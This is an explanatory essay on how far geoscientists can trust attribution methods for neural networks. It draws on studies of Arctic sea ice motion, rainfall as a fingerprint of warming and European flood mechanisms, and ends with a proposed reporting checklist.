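The axioms allow several defensible ways to divide a prediction among its inputs, so geoscientists often apply more than one method and trust what the results have in common. *Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Hoffman, Mazloff and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a network that predicts the daily motion of Arctic sea ice. Sea ice suits such a test because scientists already know much about what moves it. Ice drifts mainly with the wind, and Thorndike and Colony found in 1982 that local wind explained up to 70% of the variability in ice motion over short periods.

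The network predicts the day's ice velocity in every cell of a 25-kilometre grid. Its inputs are maps of that day's wind velocity and the previous day's ice velocity and ice concentration, which is the share of each cell that ice covers. The researchers removed the seasonal cycle from the data, so a value of zero means average conditions for that time of year. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with observations, compared with 0.78 for a linear regression.

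Hoffman and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation:

- **Variance explained:** For the linear regression, they calculated how much of the variance in ice velocity each input explained. They did not compare the regression's coefficients, because wind and ice velocity are highly correlated.
- **Perturbation:** They raised one input in one cell by half a standard deviation and measured how much the network's predictions changed, at 17 locations.
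- **Permutation importance:** They shuffled one input between days and measured how far the network's skill fell in each cell.
- **LRP:** They used the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the others, ignored the signs of the scores, and averaged the maps for predictions at 219 locations.

They left out integrated gradients and SHAP, partly because both can produce noisy maps.

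### Agreement on averages, conflict on maps

Averaged over the region, all four methods ranked wind first, the previous day's ice velocity second and ice concentration third. LRP and the perturbation test also agreed on how quickly an input's influence fades with distance.

The LRP average is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems, because ice velocity scored higher than wind at most locations. The average covers everything north of 60°N, including land and open water, where ice velocity and concentration are zero. An input of zero gets an LRP score of zero, whereas wind has values everywhere. Suppose ice covers half the area, ice velocity scores 0.6 on the ice, and wind scores 0.4 everywhere. Wind then has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, although it scores lower wherever there is ice. Permutation importance supports the ranking better because the researchers could calculate it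 only where there was ice.

The maps themselves conflicted:

| Method | Wind | Previous day's ice velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Highest in the central Arctic | Higher in the central Arctic than near coasts |
| Permutation importance | Higher near coasts | Higher near coasts |
| LRP | Fairly uniform, slightly higher near some coasts | Higher in the central Arctic than near coasts |

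Earlier observations had shown that the link between wind and ice motion weakens near coasts, where stresses within the ice are larger. Only the regression reproduced this pattern.

The maps conflict partly because they show different things. The permutation map shows where predictions get worse when the wind input is wrong. The LRP map shows where the wind influences predictions, and those predictions may be for ice hundreds of kilometres away. A coastal cell can therefore score high on one map and low on the other without either map being wrong. The regression and LRP maps both show the location of the input, but they describe different models. Hoffman and colleagues also suspect that LRP cannot properly separate wind from ice velocity, because the two are correlated.

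They also tested how closely the network resembles a linear model. They raised an input by one standard deviation, lowered it by the same amount, and recorded the changes in the prediction, r₊ and r₋. These can be split into two parts:

$$\text{linear} = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_+ - r_-), \qquad \text{nonlinear} = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_+ + r_-)$$

If raising the wind changes the prediction by +5 and lowering it changes the prediction by −3, the linear part is 4 and the nonlinear part is 1. In most of the Arctic, the linear part was two to four times as large as the nonlinear part. Many attribution methods reduce to the same calculation in a linear model, so they should have agreed fairly easily on this network, but their maps still differed.

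Hoffman and colleagues recommend averaged LRP as a "powerful tool" for networks of this kind, but acknowledge that its maps disagree with the other methods and with known physics. They plan to repeat the analysis with wind as the only input, which would remove the correlation between inputs. Their evidence supports using LRP to rank whole inputs more than reading its maps, although the maps are the main reason to choose LRP over permutation importance.

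The researchers trained the network 15 times on different selections of years, found that its skill hardly varied, and therefore explained only one of the 15. But equally accurate networks can have different explanations, as the experiments on correlated inputs showed. A further check, comparing the LRP maps of all 15 networks, would have shown how much of the coastal pattern was specific to the one they explained, and it would have needed no extra training.

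### Three methods and the same rainfall regions

In a study of rainfall, three methods agreed much more closely. Ham, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropogenic fingerprints in daily precipitation revealed by deep learning*, used 80 simulations by the climate model CESM2 to train a network to estimate a year's global mean temperature from a map of a single day's precipitation anomalies. They gave the trained network daily precipitation from satellites and from reconstructions of past weather. For 1980 to 2020, the annual averages of its estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the observed temperatures. From the mid-2010s, its estimates for more than half the days in each year were above the range of natural variability.

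To find the source of the signal, Ham and colleagues filtered the rainfall data by timescale. Variations shorter than ten days produced most of the warming trend in the estimates, while the long-term trend in rainfall produced none. They then used occlusion to locate the signal, setting a square of 7 × 7 grid cells to zero and recording the change in the estimated temperature:

$$O = F(x) - F(x \text{ with the square set to zero})$$

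They calculated O for every location and day, and mapped its trend over the 41 years. The trend was strongest over the tropical eastern Pacific, northern South America, the North Pacific, the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean. SHAP and integrated gradients highlighted the same regions.

The three methods are less independent than they sound. Occlusion and integrated gradients both used a baseline of zero, meaning average precipitation for the time of year. The gradient-based version of SHAP draws its baselines from the training data, much like expected gradients. Ham and colleagues also mapped trends, so much of the baseline's effect cancels out.

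Suppose the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one per cell, and one cell contributes x², where x is its rainfall anomaly. Unusually wet and unusually dry days then both raise the estimated temperature. Suppose also that x² averages 1 in the training data. On a day with an anomaly of 2, occlusion and integrated gradients give the cell 4, and SHAP gives it 3. On a later day with an anomaly of 3, the scores are 9, 9 and 8, so all three have risen by 5. For any such sum, the three methods must give the same trend, apart from blurring caused by the occlusion square. Their agreement therefore suggests that interactions between cells had little effect on the trends, but it is not evidence that the network or the rainfall data are accurate.

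In the *Peer Review File* for the paper, one referee asked whether occluding a single region is valid in a highly nonlinear network whose regions may interact, and why the eastern Pacific stood out but the western Pacific did not. The authors replied that in the CESM2 simulations, the increase in rainfall variability relative to natural noise is large in the eastern Pacific and the mid-latitude storm tracks but small in the equatorial western Pacific. This explains why the network learned to use those regions, something an attribution map alone cannot show.

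The other checks were stronger than the agreement between methods:

- Ham and colleagues trained five networks from different starting weights and averaged their estimates. They also trained a version on simulations from 20 climate models instead of CESM2 alone, and it still detected the signal.
- They measured the variability of observed rainfall directly. It had increased significantly in the eastern Pacific and the storm tracks, by more than natural variability in the simulations would explain.
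- Rain gauges showed a clear increase in variability in the eastern United States, which lies in one of the highlighted regions, but no organised trend in the western United States, which does not.
- A simple moisture calculation explained why variability should rise there. Rainfall variability depends roughly on how much vertical air motion varies, multiplied by the moisture near the surface. Extra moisture therefore has the largest effect where air motion already varies most.

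The direct measurements use no neural network, so an artefact of an attribution method could not have produced them. They are not fully independent, because Ham and colleagues had used two of the same rainfall datasets to help choose the regions. The rain gauges are closer to an independent test, but they cover only a small part of the highlighted area, which is mostly ocean. The conclusion about rainfall still rests mainly on the direct measurements, and the researchers used the attribution maps to decide where to look.

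### Flood mechanisms from integrated gradients

Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe*, used a single attribution method and varied other parts of the analysis. They trained long short-term memory (LSTM) networks for 1,077 river catchments to predict each day's flow from precipitation, temperature and day length over the previous 180 days. An LSTM carries information forward through a sequence, much as soil and snow store water.

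The researchers used integrated gradients to score every input on every day for the largest flow of each year. They summed the scores for the most recent week and for the earlier period, then grouped floods with similar patterns. The 53,968 floods fell into three groups, which they interpreted as floods caused by recent rain, by earlier rain that had left the soil wet, and by snowmelt. Over 70 years, snowmelt floods became significantly less common and recent-rain floods more common, as expected in a warming climate.

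Jiang and colleagues trained ten networks per catchment, each on nine tenths of the record, and averaged their attributions, which generally followed similar patterns. The conclusions also held when the team used only floods from outside the training data, predicted the next day's flow instead of the same day's, or shortened the history to 90 days. The team excluded catchments where the networks predicted poorly and compared its results with earlier flood studies.

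These checks make it unlikely that one badly trained network or one arbitrary setting produced the three patterns. But each of the ten networks trained on nine parts of the data, and any two shared eight of those parts, so they could easily have learned the same shortcut. All the attributions also came from the same method. A second method with a different baseline would have tested whether the patterns depended on the choice of method and baseline.

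The names of the mechanisms imply more than the attributions show. The networks received no data on snow or soil moisture, so "snowmelt" is an interpretation of high scores for temperature and earlier precipitation. Researchers could test this interpretation against snow records, which should show a fall in the snowpack before each flood in the snowmelt group. They could also use a hydrological model to simulate the same floods with and without the stored snow.

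### What agreement proves

Agreement among three methods is weaker evidence when their errors share a cause. Suppose each method misleads in one case out of ten. If their errors are independent, all three will mislead together in one case out of a thousand. If the errors come from a baseline that all three share, the rate could be as high as one in ten, the same as for a single method. If the network relies on an accidental correlation, every faithful method will show it, so comparing the methods cannot reveal that the correlation is accidental.

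Disagreement between methods is just as easy to misread. Krishna and colleagues named it the disagreement problem in 2022. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. This shows that the choice of method can change an explanation considerably, but it doesn't show that any of the methods was wrong. A gradient and a Shapley value would differ even if both were calculated perfectly, because a gradient measures sensitivity and a Shapley value measures contribution.

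Two versions of the same method can also give different results. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to calculate a Shapley value when an input is missing. The interventional version replaces the missing input with baseline values, regardless of the other inputs. The conditional version fills it in with values that are likely given the remaining inputs. Suppose a network computes 2x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two inputs are always equal in the data and average zero. When both equal 3, the interventional version gives x₁ a score of 6 and x₂ a score of 0. The conditional version gives each input 3, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂. Interventional scores describe what the network uses, while conditional scores describe which inputs carry information about its prediction. Two studies that both report "SHAP values" could therefore reach opposite conclusions about x₂.

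Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a sequence of checks. A researcher first confirms that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as single cells or groups of cells, then compares their baselines and how they treat missing inputs. The researcher then measures the numerical error of each method by running it with more steps or samples. The methods substantively disagree only if they still differ after these checks. By this standard, the permutation and LRP maps of the Arctic do not substantively disagree, because permutation measures a loss of skill while LRP measures a contribution to the prediction.

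An attribution map that resembles the weather is also easy to overrate. In Koprolin and colleagues' example of humidity over Zurich, the attributions for later forecast steps were stronger over western France and northern Spain, where the wind was blowing from. They call this pattern meteorologically plausible, but caution elsewhere that visual agreement with a weather field is not enough to establish a mechanism. Higgs and colleagues add that experts may reasonably disagree about what looks physical.

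### Testing the influence of wind over land

A second piece of evidence strengthens a conclusion if it would probably have come out differently had the first been misleading. Which evidence meets this standard depends on the claim. In the sea ice study, the LRP maps highlighted wind over land in predictions of ice motion offshore, and Hoffman and colleagues concluded that measurements from weather stations on land are valuable for predicting that motion. The highlighting could mean that the network uses wind over land, that such measurements improve predictions, or that wind over land moves the ice.

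The LRP scores suggest that the network uses wind over land. The regression also highlighted land, but this adds little evidence. Hoffman and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each cell, so the regressions for land cells did not account for wind over the ice. Suppose wind over the ice explains 70% of the variance in ice motion, and wind over land has a correlation of 0.8 with wind over the ice but no other link to ice motion. Wind over land alone would then explain 0.8² × 70%, or about 45%, of the variance. The regression would highlight land even if wind there added nothing to what wind over the ice already explains.

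**Perturbation.** Hoffman and colleagues changed the wind in the grid cells containing six research stations on land. This changed the network's predictions offshore, especially when the station was close to the ice. The test does not depend on the LRP rules, so it is good evidence that the network uses wind over land. As in the deletion tests, the altered input may be unrealistic, because the wind changes in one cell but not in the cells next to it.

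Wind over land is correlated with wind offshore, so retrained networks with equal skill may rely on wind over land to different degrees. Explaining all 15 trained networks would show whether they share this reliance.

Training new networks without wind over land would test whether including it improves predictions. If skill stayed the same, the offshore wind would already contain the useful information. A drop in skill would show that wind over land adds information, but not necessarily that it moves the ice, because the network might be using it to correct errors in the offshore winds, which are partly modelled. To test how useful the stations are without offshore wind data, the researchers could train a network on only the station measurements and the previous day's ice.

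A conventional model of sea ice and ocean driven by prescribed winds provides a physical reference for the network. In such a model, wind pushes only on the ice and water directly beneath it, so the sensitivity of offshore ice to wind over land is exactly zero. If the network's sensitivity is not zero, it uses wind over land as a substitute for something else. The reference is limited because prescribed winds cannot respond to one another, whereas in the real atmosphere, air that starts over land can reach the ice. At 10 metres per second, air travels more than 800 kilometres in a day.

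A controlled experiment with a model that simulates the atmosphere and the ice together could settle the physical question, as far as that model is realistic. Researchers would run pairs of simulations that differ only in the initial wind over one stretch of land, and compare the ice a day later. Hoffman and colleagues did not run such an experiment. Of the five kinds of evidence, only this one changes the wind and lets the atmosphere and the ice respond, and its errors probably differ from the network's.

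The perturbation test supported the first claim for one network. Testing whether the stations are useful still requires training networks with and without them, and testing the physical claim requires the coupled simulations. Adding integrated gradients and SHAP to the LRP maps would mostly have provided more evidence for the first claim.

### Interpretable models instead of maps

Some researchers think scientists should avoid needing such maps. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or sums of simple functions. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be equivalent to the model and make it unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, interpretable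 models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

O'Loughlin and colleagues made a related case for climate science in 2025. When a conventional climate model behaves strangely, its developers can often trace the behaviour to a particular part, such as the equations for clouds, and test that part separately. O'Loughlin's team wants to understand AI models in the same way, by connecting a model's behaviour to its components, not just its inputs. A hybrid such as NeuralGCM suits this approach because a researcher can examine its learned treatment of clouds apart from its conventional solver for air motion.

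The sea ice study gives Rudin's argument some support. The linear regression was almost as accurate as the network, and its map of the wind's influence was the only one that matched earlier observations. But the regression was harder to interpret than its simplicity suggests, because wind and ice velocity were correlated. Hoffman and colleagues therefore could not judge the inputs' importance directly from the coefficients and had to choose another measure. Knowing what a simple model computes does not settle which of two correlated inputs matters in the real world.

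The rainfall study appears to count against Rudin, but it compared the network with only one simple model. A linear regression on the same daily maps reached correlations of only 0.33 and 0.36 with observed temperatures for 1980 to 2020, compared with 0.88 for the network. The regression could not treat both unusually wet and unusually dry days as signs of warming. A second referee remarked that the changes in rainfall variability alone seemed to provide a fairly good fingerprint of warming. A regression given the squared anomalies could treat wet and dry extremes alike, and might recover much of the missing skill. In that case, the network and its attribution maps would have helped to find a good input for an interpretable model.

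Defenders of attribution can also reply that a method such as integrated gradients divides one difference in output among the inputs, and can do so exactly, without replacing the model with a simpler one. Higgs and colleagues add that scientists can apply the same tests to each new weather model soon after its release, whereas an analysis of components may have to start again whenever the design changes. They point out that conventional weather models are also too complex for anyone to understand fully by reading their parts.

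When a prediction problem has a few meaningful inputs, it makes sense to try an interpretable model first and use a neural network only if it is clearly more accurate. No interpretable model can currently replace a global forecasting system such as Aurora, so scientists who want to examine such a system have to combine attributions with tests of its behaviour and, where possible, of its components.

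### What a study should report

Attribution maps can persuade readers too easily. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining that explanation. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (2024) cites a review in which a third of technical evaluations of explanation methods used only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples.

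In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The right-hand column applies it to the LRP analysis of sea ice.

| What to report | In the sea ice study |
|---|---|
| The model, its training and the output explained | A convolutional network that predicts ice velocity in each cell |
| The units that receive scores, and any processing before display | Grid cells, with scores averaged, rescaled and shown without signs |
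| The baseline | Zero, meaning average conditions for the time of year |
| What it means for an input to be missing or changed | Half a standard deviation added, or values from another day |
| The path or sampling design | Two LRP rules, applied to predictions at 219 locations |
| Which axioms the method satisfies | Not discussed |
| Numerical error, randomness and uncertainty | One of 15 trained networks explained |
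| Sanity checks, such as randomised weights | None reported |
| A test of faithfulness or stability | Perturbations at 17 locations |
| Known failures that may apply | Correlated inputs, and no score for inputs equal to zero |

Hoffman and colleagues did most of the things on the list before it was written, but they left out the sanity check. That omission matters because a rule that ignores negative signals might produce a similar map even from a network with random weights.

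Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an established standard, and a study could complete every item and still draw the wrong conclusion. For geoscience, the checklist needs additions. A study should report the baseline in physical units and the network's output for that baseline. If it compares several methods, it should state which of them share a baseline or a formula, so that readers do not count the same evidence twice. It should also show how much the maps, and not just the accuracy, vary between retrained networks.

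The wording of the conclusion matters too. Sarpong and Commey list claims, taken from published studies, that no standard attribution supports without strong extra assumptions. These include the claims that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's score, and that a higher-scoring input matters more for the underlying phenomenon. For the weather stations in the Arctic, a supportable claim would be that one network's predictions of ice motion respond to its wind inputs for land cells.
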